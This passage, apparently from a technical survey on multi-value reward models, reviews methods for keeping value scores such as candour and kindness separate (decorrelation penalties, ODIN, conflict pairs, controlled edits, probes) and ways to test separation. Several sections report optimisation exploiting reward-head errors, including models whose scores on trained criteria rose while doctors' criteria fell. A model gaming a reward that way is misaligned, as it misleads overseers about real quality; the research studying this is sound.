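Even without the penalty, ordinary training can entangle correlated values when every label is right. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) showed this with two factors that have a correlation of 0.8. The model has to estimate both factors from x₁ and x₂, which are noisy measurements of each. The paper compared three solutions, first on data with the same correlation and then on uncorrelated data.

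| Training objective | Estimate of the first factor | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels, with independent outputs | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels, with conditionally independent outputs | x₁ only | 90.9% | 90.9% |

(The paper gives the noise a variance of 0.01, but these results match a variance of 0.1.)

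When trained on labels alone, the model uses the second measurement to help estimate the first factor, which improves its predictions as long as the correlation lasts. A reward model could likewise use signs of candour to help estimate kindness, if signs of candour are easy to read and signs of kindness are hard. Requiring independence replaces the small positive weight on the second measurement with a larger negative one, and the model does worse on both datasets.

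Funke and colleagues also prove a version of this result that isn't limited to linear models. If the true factors s₁ and s₂ share information, then requiring their learned representations to have zero mutual information, I(z₁; z₂) = 0, means that I(z_k; s_k) < H(s_k) for at least one factor s_k, where H is entropy. At least one representation therefore lacks some information about its factor. If both were complete, they would share whatever information the factors share, so they couldn't be independent.

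They propose conditional independence instead:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0.

For values, this means that among answers with the same true kindness, the candour and kindness scores should be unrelated. The same should hold among answers with the same true candour. Scores that measure both values exactly meet this condition, no matter how strongly the values are correlated.

To train a network this way, Funke and colleagues group examples that have the same label for one attribute. Within each group, they combine one example's representation of that attribute with another example's representation of the remaining attributes. A second network learns to distinguish these artificial combinations from real ones, while the main network learns to make them indistinguishable. In one experiment, they selected photographs of faces so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women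 weren't. A classifier trained on labels alone failed to recognise 49% of the men who weren't smiling, and the conditional penalty reduced this to 25%.

The method needs categorical labels, and someone must decide in advance which correlations the model shouldn't use. It also loses some accuracy if the correlation never changes, as the fall from 91.9% to 90.9% shows.

### Hidden correlations within a label

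Conditional independence fails in turn when a label is too coarse. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, give the example of software that recognises people's activities from motion sensors. The label "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, which they call modes, and one user may hardly ever walk briskly. We can therefore infer something about the user from the mode even when we already know the activity is walking.

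Let a₁ be the activity, m₁ its mode and a₂ the user. Hu and Chen prove by contradiction that if I(m₁; a₂ | a₁) > 0, then requiring I(z₁; z₂ | a₁) = 0 means that z₁ no longer fully determines the mode, z₂ no longer fully determines the user, or both. If both representations were complete, the relation between mode and user would also appear between z₁ and z₂ among the examples labelled "walking", which would violate the requirement. The model needs the mode to classify activities correctly because brisk walking resembles running.

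Value labels are often coarse. Suppose raters mark answers to patients only as kind or unkind. Some kind answers offer comfort, while others tell the patient what to do next, and the practical ones are usually more candid. A correlation penalty applied among all answers marked "kind" would push the model to distinguish the two forms of kindness less clearly or to lose information about candour.

Hu and Chen therefore require independence only among examples of the same mode, I(z₁; z₂ | m₁) = 0. They derive this condition from a causal model in which the two true representations are connected only through the mode. Since modes have no labels, their method, CoDID, alternates between clustering the examples and training the representations. A cluster that mixes two modes would bring the problem back, so CoDID weights the artificial combinations of representations to preserve the correlation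 within the cluster, and uses the learned weights to decide where to split it.

The table shows how accurately several methods predicted the main attribute. For the first three datasets, the test set reversed the correlations in the training data. The fourth tested the methods on people who weren't in the training data.

| Dataset | Labels only | Independence | Independence given the attribute | CoDID |
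|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 79.2% | 56.9% | 58.5% | 85.2% |
| Coloured clothing | 77.8% | 62.1% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| Dogs and backgrounds | 55.6% | 52.3% | 53.0% | 68.3% |
| Human activities | 71.2% | 74.9% | 71.4% | 86.2% |

On the three image datasets, both simpler penalties did worse than no penalty. On the coloured digits, requiring independence lowered the mutual information between the representations from 0.41 to 0.22 but raised their error in predicting the attributes from 0.12 to 0.38. A developer who measured only the dependence between the representations would have mistaken this result for an improvement.

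Across seven datasets, CoDID was on average 10.3 percentage points more accurate than training on labels alone. But it put only about a quarter of the dog images in the right breed cluster, so finding the true modes can't fully explain its advantage on those images. All the datasets contain images or sensor readings, so it is unclear how well the method would find different forms of kindness in text.

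### Penalising changes to a language model

Multi-Value Alignment pushes values apart in a different place. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, don't train reward heads. They train a separate update θ_i to a language model's parameters for each value i, and later add the updates together. Their loss is

L = Σ L_DPO(θ_i) + α Σ HSIC(θ_i, θ_j),

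where the second sum runs over pairs of values. L_DPO is the loss of direct preference optimisation, which, like Jang and colleagues' method, trains directly on preferences. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence and replaces mutual information, which is hard to calculate for so many parameters. It can detect non-linear relations that an orthogonality penalty would miss. To save computation, they train one update at a time and penalise its dependence on the earlier ones.

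The final model's parameters are the original parameters plus ω₁θ₁ + … + ω_nθ_n. Each weight ω_i can be between 0 and 1, and the weights don't have to sum to 1. Xu and colleagues call this extrapolation, because it permits larger changes than averaging the updates would. They tried many combinations of weights and kept those that no other combination beat on every value.

They tested the method on LLaMA2-7B with 160,000 dialogues labelled for helpfulness or harmlessness, and used two existing reward models to score the answers.

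| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Separate updates, no penalty or extrapolation | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Extrapolation only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

The penalty accounted for most of the improvement. It also worked better than an orthogonality penalty, and results were similar for α values of 1, 10 and 50.

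These results are consistent with the limit of 0.8, because independent parameter updates can still produce correlated values. For example, two unrelated changes to a language model can both make it prefer the same good answers. The experiment therefore supports reducing interference between updates, but provides little evidence about whether reward scores should be uncorrelated.

It is also unclear whether independence caused the gains. Xu and colleagues report that the penalised updates lie closer together, and take this as a sign that these updates change the original model less. Smaller changes could explain part of the improvement. Their theoretical argument doesn't settle the question, because it assumes what it needs to prove, that more dependent updates lose more reward.

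### Separating a stated reason from everything else

Another way to split a reward is to ask why someone preferred a response. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method for robots in which each comparison can include a short reason, such as "the cube is larger".

A language model converts the reason into a list of numbers ψ and the task description into a list θ. A trained network converts the robot's trajectory into a list φ, and the reward is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

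φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ)ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. If D∥ and D⊥ are the preferred trajectory's leads on these two parts, the main losses are:

- reason loss: −log σ(D∥)
- equality loss: D⊥²
- inequality loss: −log σ(D∥ − D⊥), plus the ordinary loss −log σ(D∥ + D⊥)

Every version uses the reason loss with either the equality or the inequality loss. The reason loss trains the stated reason to explain the preference, and the equality loss stops the remainder from explaining it. Another term penalises the model if r∥ accounts for more than a set share of the reward's magnitude, which keeps the remainder from disappearing.

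The patient example shows a risk of the equality loss. Suppose a rater prefers A because it is more candid, and the remainder contains only kindness. After weighting, A leads by 0.9 on candour and trails by 0.4 on kindness. The equality loss is 0.16 and pushes the kindness difference towards zero, although B is kinder. The inequality loss allows the difference to remain, since it penalises the remainder only for favouring the preferred answer. The first term of the inequality loss is −log σ(1.3), or 0.24, and would fall if B's lead on kindness grew.

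Hwang and colleagues tested the method in simulations where a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the "pick" task and always blue in the "place" task, and the test swapped the colours. In another experiment, they trained on three tasks and tested on a new one. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly. The second column shows results for a method adapted from Peng and colleagues' feature questions. This method adds the reasons as an extra loss without splitting the reward.

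| Test | No reasons | Reasons as an extra loss | Equality version | Inequality version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, colours swapped | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Place, colours swapped | 82.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 80.7% |
| New task | 54.7% | 55.3% | 66.3% | 62.7% |

The equality version suits the cube tasks because the trajectories in each pair differed almost only in size and colour. Without the equality loss, average accuracy on swapped colours fell from 87% to 73%. The inequality version did better on a harder test with video images, several possible reasons and misleading background colours. It ranked 79% and 90% of pairs correctly on the two tasks, compared with 71% and 76% for the equality version and 37% and 23% without reasons. Providing reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was enough to raise accuracy on the "pick" task from 54% to 78%.

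Programs generated all the preferences and reasons in these experiments, so the reasons were more reliable than people's would be. ReCouPLe splits each trajectory's features into two orthogonal parts, but this doesn't make the two parts of the reward statistically uncorrelated. The stated reasons specify what the split should mean, which a decorrelation penalty alone doesn't do.

### Length and other nuisances

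A penalty on correlation has a better case when one of the two quantities shouldn't affect the reward. Language models often learn to write longer answers during reinforcement learning because raters tend to prefer them, even when the extra text adds nothing. *ODIN* (2024) addresses this with two heads, one for quality and one for length. The usual loss on overall preferences applies to the sum of their scores, r_Q + r_L, so the length head can absorb the effect of length on the votes. A second loss is

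|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length).

It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with the answer's length in words or word pieces and the length score correlates perfectly with it. After training, developers discard the length head and use only the quality score as the reward. One version also includes an orthogonality loss.

*ODIN* nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. Language models trained on its quality score did better than models trained on an ordinary reward at the same answer length. Subtracting a length penalty during reinforcement learning also helped, but less.

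Length suits this treatment because a program can measure it exactly, and developers don't plan to use the length score. The limit √(1 − ρ²) still applies. If true quality has a 0.3 correlation with length, the quality score can still reach a 0.95 correlation with true quality, which is a small loss for removing a large bias. If the correlation with length is 0.8, the limit is only 0.6. Like ArmoRM's verbosity correction, the penalty is also poorly suited to questions that need long answers. Developers should therefore check how strongly length and quality are correlated for their own prompts before removing the whole correlation.

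### Balanced data and conflict pairs

If both values matter, it is better to change the data than to restrict the scores. In Funke and colleagues' linear example, when the factors are uncorrelated in the training data, the second measurement doesn't help the model predict the first factor. We calculate that a model trained on labels alone would then explain 90.9% of the variance at either correlation, the same as with the conditional penalty.

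Giving rare combinations more weight can balance existing data. Suppose half the answers are high on each value and the two values have a correlation of 0.6. Then 40% of answers are high on both, 40% are low on both, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 10%. Weights of 0.625 for the common combinations and 2.5 for the rare ones give each combination a quarter of the total. The uneven weights make the estimates noisier, so 1,000 weighted answers are worth about 640 equally weighted ones, according to the standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².

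Giving conflict pairs more weight wastes data when the values rarely conflict. Helpfulness and correctness conflict in only 2.7% of HelpSteer pairs. Giving those pairs half the total weight would reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 pairs to about 105, and a few wrong labels among those pairs could do great damage. Developers would do better to write or search for more conflict pairs and have people label them for both values.

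The dataset should still include ordinary pairs. If it contained only conflict pairs, the kinder answer would always be the less candid one, and a kindness head could fit every label just by penalizing candour. Mixing the two kinds of pair prevents this shortcut, but balancing them can't correct the labels. If a halo effect leads raters to call the more candid answer kinder as well, a real conflict pair is recorded as an ordinary one, and reweighting the pairs can't recover the conflict.

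## What can a model's scores show about whether its values are separate?

A reward model can do well on every value without separating any of them. Suppose a developer tests a candour head and a kindness head on labelled pairs, and the two values favour the same answer in 80% of the pairs. Both heads have in fact learned one general quality score, which picks the better answer in 95% of those pairs. The other 20% are conflict pairs, where any answer the score picks is better on one value and worse on the other. One head is then right exactly when the other is wrong, so their accuracy averages 50%. Over all pairs, the average accuracy of the two heads is

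0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

Copied heads score higher when the two values conflict less often. Helpfulness and correctness conflict in 2.7% of HelpSteer pairs, and at that rate the copied heads would average 93.8%. Developers can detect copied heads by comparing each head with the other value's labels, deliberately changing the answers or the weights, or changing the training.

### Every head against every value

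The easiest test measures each head's accuracy on the labels for every value, not just its own. The table compares the copied heads with two separate heads that are also 86% accurate. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the copied score favours each value equally often in conflict pairs, and that the separate heads make errors equally often in both kinds of pair.

| Head | Copied, candour labels | Copied, kindness labels | Separate, candour labels | Separate, kindness labels |
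|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | 86% | 86% | 86% | 72% |
| Kindness | 86% | 86% | 72% | 86% |

The separate candour head matches 86% of the kindness labels in ordinary pairs but only 14% in conflict pairs, because the more candid answer in those pairs is the less kind one. A head fails the test if it predicts another value's labels as well as its own. Even a perfect candour head would match 80% of the kindness labels, so a high match with another value isn't a failure by itself. A perfect head's accuracy is higher on its own labels than on the other value's, and the gap equals the share of conflict pairs. That gap is 20 points here but would be only 2.7 points for helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer.

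Psychologists have used a similar table since 1959, when Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait–multimethod matrix, which shows the correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. For a reward model, the traits are the values, and the two methods are the model's heads and people's ratings. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, lists the criteria. The candour head should correlate more strongly with people's candour ratings than with their kindness ratings or with the kindness head. Its correlation with the candour ratings should also be higher than the correlation between people's ratings of the two values. If the candour head has a correlation of 0.7 with the candour ratings but 0.85 with the kindness head, it does not meet these criteria.

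Closely related values can fail these criteria even if the heads are good. In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.943. Given the reliability of 0.92 estimated earlier, even a perfect helpfulness score would correlate with the average ratings at only about 0.96 (the square root of 0.92). It would barely pass, and a slightly worse score would fail. Such a failure shows that the ratings hardly distinguish the two values, so developers would need better labels before they could judge the heads.

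Extra columns make the table more informative. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) checks lists of grading criteria by mixing in decoys, such as criteria from a neighbouring field and generic statements about quality. Developers of a reward model could similarly add columns for overall preference and length. The copied heads would then predict overall preference better than they predict candour or kindness. Some agreement with overall preference is normal, but a candour head should predict candour best.

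Correlations between heads can't show on their own whether each head measures its intended value. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) reports that the correlations between its five reward dimensions are all below 0.47 and takes this as a sign of independence. But a kindness head that counted commas instead of measuring kindness would probably also have a low correlation with a candour head.

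*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* provides a real table of this kind. Its method, MAHALO, gives one language model separate output heads for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. These heads write answers instead of scoring them, but we can still check whether each head's answers score highest on that head's value. The researchers scored the answers with reward models they had trained for each value.

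| Answers from | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.631 | 0.347 | 0.224 |
| Honesty head | 0.626 | 0.352 | 0.230 |
| Truthfulness head | 0.626 | 0.346 | 0.229 |

Training improved every head over the original model in all three columns, but it didn't make the heads very different from one another. The helpfulness and honesty heads lead on their own values by only about half a point, which is similar to the variation between runs, and the truthfulness head doesn't lead on truthfulness.

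### Accuracy on conflict pairs

Testing only on conflict pairs makes a difference between the heads much easier to see. If two heads copy the same score, their accuracies on these pairs add up to 100%. For example, if both copy a quality score that favours the more candid answer in 70% of conflicts, the candour head gets 70% and the kindness head gets 30%, so the candour figure alone would be misleading. The heads pass if both accuracies are well above 50%.

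Ordinary test sets often contain too few conflict pairs to estimate accuracy on them precisely, so developers have to collect more deliberately. If helpfulness and correctness conflicted as often as they do in HelpSteer, 1,000 pairs would include 27 conflict pairs. A head that got 70% of those right would have a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 87%. With 500 conflict pairs, the interval would shrink to about 66% to 74%.

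Two values can conflict on many samples even when their average correlation is high. In the data for MAHALO, helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.715 but disagree on 24.2% of samples. The researchers assembled 7,500 pairs on which these two values conflict. They seem to have trained on these pairs and kept the usual test prompts, since the original model's scores are identical to those in the main experiment. A model trained on the pairs with a single output head scored 0.34 for helpfulness and 0.07 for honesty, far below the original model's 0.58 and 0.30. With separate heads, the helpfulness head scored 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.35 for honesty, and the honesty head scored 0.60 and 0.36. Each head was now best on its own value, by 0.015 for helpfulness and 0.01 for honesty. The experiment clearly shows that training one head on contradictory labels harms the model, but the separate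 heads still specialise only slightly.

As in training, conflict pairs aren't enough by themselves, because a "kindness" head that only penalised candour would rank them all correctly. Results for both kinds of pair should therefore appear side by side.

### Edits that change one value

Editing answers, for example by adding a sympathetic opening to answer A, can show whether the kindness head responds to kindness or to something that usually comes with it, such as length. Labelled pairs can't show this. Making such edits to many answers for each value gives a table of the average change in each head's score. A head's score should change when its own value is edited and hardly change when the others are. A correlation between two values in ordinary answers doesn't justify a larger response to the other value's edits, because each edit is supposed to change only one value.

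Language models can make such edits cheaply, but they tend to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction for this. They want to measure the average effect of an attribute on a reward R:

effect = average of [R(response with the attribute) − R(same response without it)].

Their method rewrites each response twice. To measure how candour affects a candid answer's score, a language model first makes the answer less candid, then makes it candid again. The method compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. If the language model always tidies up the grammar, both rewrites benefit equally and the improvement cancels out.

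Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by estimating how starting with a vowel affects a review's reward, which it shouldn't. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero. Across the dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many mistakes they added, while the other estimates became increasingly wrong.

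The correction also matters for real reward models. The method estimated much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and a larger effect of sentiment, than a comparison of average rewards for responses with and without each attribute. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' apparent bias towards long answers may be mainly due to poor measurement. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60. They tested only overall rewards, but developers could apply the same formula to each head.

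The method makes two assumptions that are doubtful for values. The first is that unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the edit. But a language model may well cut comforting sentences to make an answer more candid and add them to make it less candid. If the candid version is less kind by 0.3, a correct kindness head will show an effect of −0.3 and look entangled with candor. The second assumption is that unintended changes add a fixed amount to the reward, whatever the rest of the answer contains. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes ideal edits of a single attribute as intractable in text and uses rewrites meant to change as little else as possible. People should therefore check the edited answers on the values that were meant to stay fixed, and developers should discard answers in which those values changed.

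A head must also respond strongly enough to its own value. A head that gave every answer the same score would pass any test that checked only for unwanted changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models used as judges by making small edits to answers. Seven kinds of edit changed an answer's substance, and five changed only its register, such as its formality. Human annotators decided which way each edit should move the verdict. On average, the judges scored 0.945 for stability under changes of register but only 0.319 for responsiveness to changes of substance. Their verdicts mostly changed as they should when a claim became broader, but largely failed to when a claim became more definite. That would be a serious weakness in a candour head, because "this may be cancer" and "this is cancer" differ in how definite they are.

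### Changing the weights

Developers can also change the weights and check whether the new overall scores match the choices of people with those priorities. In the patient example, people who give candour a weight of 0.3 and kindness a weight of 0.7 prefer the gentle answer B (0.85) to the plain answer A (0.6). The mixed scores that replaced kindness with candour plus kindness fitted every vote by the first rater, but with the new weights they total 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so the model ranks the pair wrongly.

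The new weights have to come from people's stated priorities, because weights fitted to the new votes could compensate for the mixing. Stated weights are rough, and they mean little unless people know how large a one-point difference is on each value.

The test should concentrate on pairs whose order depends on the weights, as the order of A and B does. If the heads are copies of one another, changing the weights never changes a ranking. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 1,000 random pairs, with simulated rewards as the standard.

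Small changes after reweighting are hard to interpret. For mathematics problems, MAHALO has one output head for accuracy and another for engagement, meaning how clear and interesting the explanation is. Moving all the weight from the accuracy head to the engagement head raised engagement from 86.7% to 88.4% and lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 72.7%. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* presents results like these as smooth control with limited interference, but two heads that had learned nearly the same thing would also interfere very little. For helpfulness and honesty, an equal mixture of the two heads scored slightly higher on both values than either head alone, which we would not expect if changing the weights traded one value for the other.

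### EVALUESTEER and the pull of style

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) systematically varies users' priorities, but it describes them in the prompt instead of setting weights. Its user profiles are based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in over 100 countries about religion, family, politics and similar subjects. The benchmark combines each of 18 value profiles with 16 style profiles. The value profiles differ in whether they favor traditional or secular values, and survival or self-expression. The style profiles specify whether the user likes answers that are long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

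For each of 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote two answers that lean towards opposite sides of a value, and then rewrote both in different styles. Each conversation provides six pairs of answers. In four, the answers differ on the value and may also differ in style. In the other two, they differ only in style. Because style and value vary independently, the benchmark can show whether style or value decided a model's choice. People who checked a sample judged 98.6% of the items valid.

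Ghate and colleagues tested four language models as judges and two reward models trained as classifiers. Without any information about the user, the best-performing model picked the right answer 42% of the time. With the full profile, which contains about 200 statements on values and four on style, it reached about 75%. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%, about 25 points higher. This gap is partly due to the benchmark's design, since Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given just the relevant statements. Still, the gap suggests that the models have trouble finding the one statement that matters among 200.

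The conflicts between value and style are more relevant to separability. In these pairs, one answer matches only the user's values and the other matches only their preferred style. Without instructions on which to prioritise, the six models scored the style match higher about two thirds of the time, an average gap of 33 percentage points. The largest gap was 47 points, for a Skywork reward model. The bias remained when Ghate and colleagues gave the models four statements of each kind, so the imbalance in the profiles doesn't explain it.

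EVALUESTEER tests steering by prompt, and none of the models had a separate head for each value. A low score could mean that a model ignored the profile, misread it or preferred style all along. But the pairs would work well for testing value heads. A head for traditional values should give about the same score to two answers that take the same position on religion in different styles. This is worth checking, given the two-thirds preference for style.

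### Retraining without one value's labels

Another test is to remove the labels for one value, retrain the model and compare the two versions. If the kindness head learned kindness from its labels, it should become much less accurate on conflict pairs without them. If its accuracy stays the same, either the head was already relying on something else or the conflict pairs don't measure kindness. The candour head's accuracy should change little. If it falls, the kindness labels had improved the features the candour head uses, and if it rises, they had interfered with that head.

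The comparison has to use accuracy on each value. When Liu and colleagues removed the supervision from their Variational Reward Model, overall accuracy hardly changed, but this did not show whether the named weights had lost their meaning.

Developers should repeat the training from several random starting points, called seeds. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be chance. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.3 points. Developers can also check whether the correlation between different seeds' "kindness" scores drops when the kindness labels are removed. It may drop because overall preferences don't determine a score that has no labels of its own. If the scores still agree, that doesn't prove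 them right, because all the runs may share the same bias.

Experiments that remove one value's labels and repeat the training over several seeds are hard to find. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* reports a superficially similar experiment, which leaves out one of its five reward dimensions at a time. On Android World, a benchmark of phone tasks, performance fell by 6.9% without the helpfulness dimension and by 0.8% without the coherence dimension. These drops show how useful each dimension is to an agent, but they give little evidence about whether the dimensions are separate, because a helpfulness score that actually measured general quality would also be useful.

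### After optimising against one head

Scores that look separate on existing answers may not stay separate when a developer trains a language model to raise one of them. Training favours whatever raises that score, including errors in how the head measures the value. Suppose candour and kindness are uncorrelated in the test data, and the "kindness" score is actually kindness minus half of candour. The score still has a high correlation with true kindness, 0.89. But if both values are normally distributed, answers that score two standard deviations above the mean will, on average, be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean for kindness and 0.9 below it for candour.

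A test could run as follows:

1. Train a language model against the kindness head alone, and save it at several points.
2. Collect answers to new prompts from the original model and from each saved version.
3. Ask independent judges to rate all the answers on each value, without knowing which version wrote them.
4. From the original model's answers, select a reference group that the judges consider as kind as the new answers.

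The kindness head fails if its score rises but the judges see no gain in kindness. It also fails if the new answers are much less candid than equally kind answers in the reference group. The reference group is necessary because kinder answers may be less candid on average, in which case even a correct kindness head would lower candour. The candour head fails if its score does not change while the judges see a clear loss of candour.

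Published examples of the whole procedure are hard to find. One of the closest is an experiment with MAHALO's reward models, in which the original language model writes an answer in steps. At each step, it generates five continuations and keeps the one that the reward model for a single value scores highest.

| Reward model that chose | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.190 |
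| Helpfulness | 0.671 | 0.405 | 0.279 |
| Honesty | 0.645 | 0.469 | 0.338 |
| Truthfulness | 0.635 | 0.439 | 0.330 |

Choosing answers for helpfulness also raised honesty by 10 points, and choosing for honesty raised truthfulness more than choosing for truthfulness did. But the scores came from the researchers' own reward models, which may all give generally good answers higher scores, and that could explain much of this pattern. The mathematics results are more trustworthy because the correct answers are known. Choosing for engagement raised engagement from 51% to 72%, while accuracy barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Choosing for accuracy raised it to 76% but lowered engagement to 47%. When GPT-4o, which hadn't supplied the engagement labels, judged the answers, choosing for engagement still helped, but the gain was smaller, from 81% to 90%.

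Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, measured the effect on a second value more independently. They rewrote 3,667 answers to be warmer without changing their content, trained five language models to imitate them, and asked the models factual and medical questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Two of the models, when trained instead on colder versions of the same answers, did about as well as before or better, so additional training alone can't explain the errors. A general benchmark can easily miss this loss, since scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. But the study trained models on examples rather than against a warmth head, so it can't show whether such a head would confuse warmth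 with agreement.

Reinforcement learning can also raise scores on the trained criteria at the expense of others. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), language models learned to answer medical questions with a reward based on detailed criteria for each question. Their scores on those criteria rose, while their scores on separate criteria written by practising doctors fell below the untrained model's. This happened when the reward explicitly added up the scores on each criterion. The doctors' criteria weren't used in training, but a language model judged the answers against both sets, so its errors could affect both.

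Scores for other values can fall even when the head being tested is separate from them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared language models trained with 0%, 10% and 30% of the weight on a score that predicts whether users will react with a heart. Helpfulness and safety scores fell as this weight increased. But helpfulness and safety also had less weight in training, which could cause the same decline even if the scores were perfectly separate. A test of one head should therefore keep the training effort on the other values the same, or train on that head alone.

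An absence of change doesn't prove separability either. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that three popular methods of preference training, applied to two common datasets, hardly altered the opinions that language models expressed. If training changes nothing, the other values stay constant whether or not the heads are separate. Results therefore need to include the change in the target value as well as the changes in the others. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) reports both for models trained to rate a chosen value lower in a survey. For one model, ratings of self-direction fell by 2.96 points, while ratings of the other nine values changed by 0.28 points on average. But that average would be the same if one of the nine had changed by 2.5 points and the other eight not at all. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) proposes to measure how values change together after such an intervention,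 which would make a pattern like this easier to notice.

### Labels from another source

Having the same people rate new answers is a good check on overfitting, but their ratings will repeat any error they all share, such as a halo effect. Labels are independent only if they come from different raters or judges, who assess one value at a time without first giving an overall preference. The table shows where the tests need independent labels.

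| Test | What has to be independent of the training labels |
|---|---|
| Every head against every value | The labels for every value |
| Conflict pairs | The labels, including those used to find the pairs |
| Controlled edits | The check that only the intended value changed |
| Changed weights | The overall choices and the stated priorities |
| Retraining without one value | Nothing, to show that the labels had an effect. The test labels, to show that the effect concerns the named value |
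| Optimising against one head | The judgements of all values, including the one optimised |

The judge's independence from the reward head matters most after optimisation, because a judge that shares the head's errors will give high scores to the answers that exploit them. In *MINT* (2026), the same language model scores answers for both training and evaluation. Its instructions tell it to score two qualities independently and give examples in which they diverge, such as a curt but effective answer. This may well reduce halo effects, but the evaluation can't reveal any error that remains in the judge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) takes more care to avoid shared errors. It relies mainly on human ratings, because language models may share biases with the models they judge, and it doesn't let a judge rate models from its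 own developer.

A judge from another developer can still confuse the values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.75 between GPT-4o's and human annotators' ratings of the values in an answer. This is reassuring about the judge in general, but, like the 86% at the start, it is an average across values and can't show whether the judge tells them apart. Developers should test the judge against people's ratings with the same table of every score against every value.

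*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for halo effects in 12 language models that graded essays on several traits. It measured the correlation between a judge's scores on different traits that a statistical model of the ratings left unexplained. This averaged 0.26 for the language models, nearly zero for one group of human raters and 0.26 for another. In a second analysis, which scored people and models on the same traits and in the same way, the human raters had the higher correlations. On one set of essays, the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, while the typical language model had 0.19. So it isn't clear that people are the safer choice. Asking a separate question for each value should help with either kind of judge, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion at a time in its main experiments for this reason.

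## What do probes and interventions inside the model show?

If a model's candour and kindness scores rise and fall together, researchers can't tell from the scores alone where the model mixes the two values. The backbone's features may already combine them, or the heads may combine them after the features have kept them separate. To find out, researchers train probes to test what information the features contain, use attribution to calculate what each part of the network contributes to a score, and intervene on the features and measure how the scores change.

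### What a linear probe can find

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a finished model's features, without changing the model itself. For two classes, such as kind and unkind, it predicts

P(kind) = σ(a·h + b),

where h is the list of features, and training sets the coefficients a and the constant b. If the probe classifies new answers well, the features contain information about kindness in a form that a linear head could use.

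The reward may still not depend on that information. Suppose a backbone has two features that measure candour and kindness exactly, so answers A, B and C in the patient example have features (2, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 3). A reward head with coefficients (1, 0) scores them 2, 0.5 and 0, so kindness has no effect on the reward. A probe with coefficients (0, 1) still recovers their kindness values of 0, 1 and 3. Setting the second feature to 0 would make the probe output 0 for every answer but would not change any reward.

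A probe can also succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies kindness, such as response length. If the probe fails, the backbone may still store kindness in a form that a linear function can't extract.

### MRMBench

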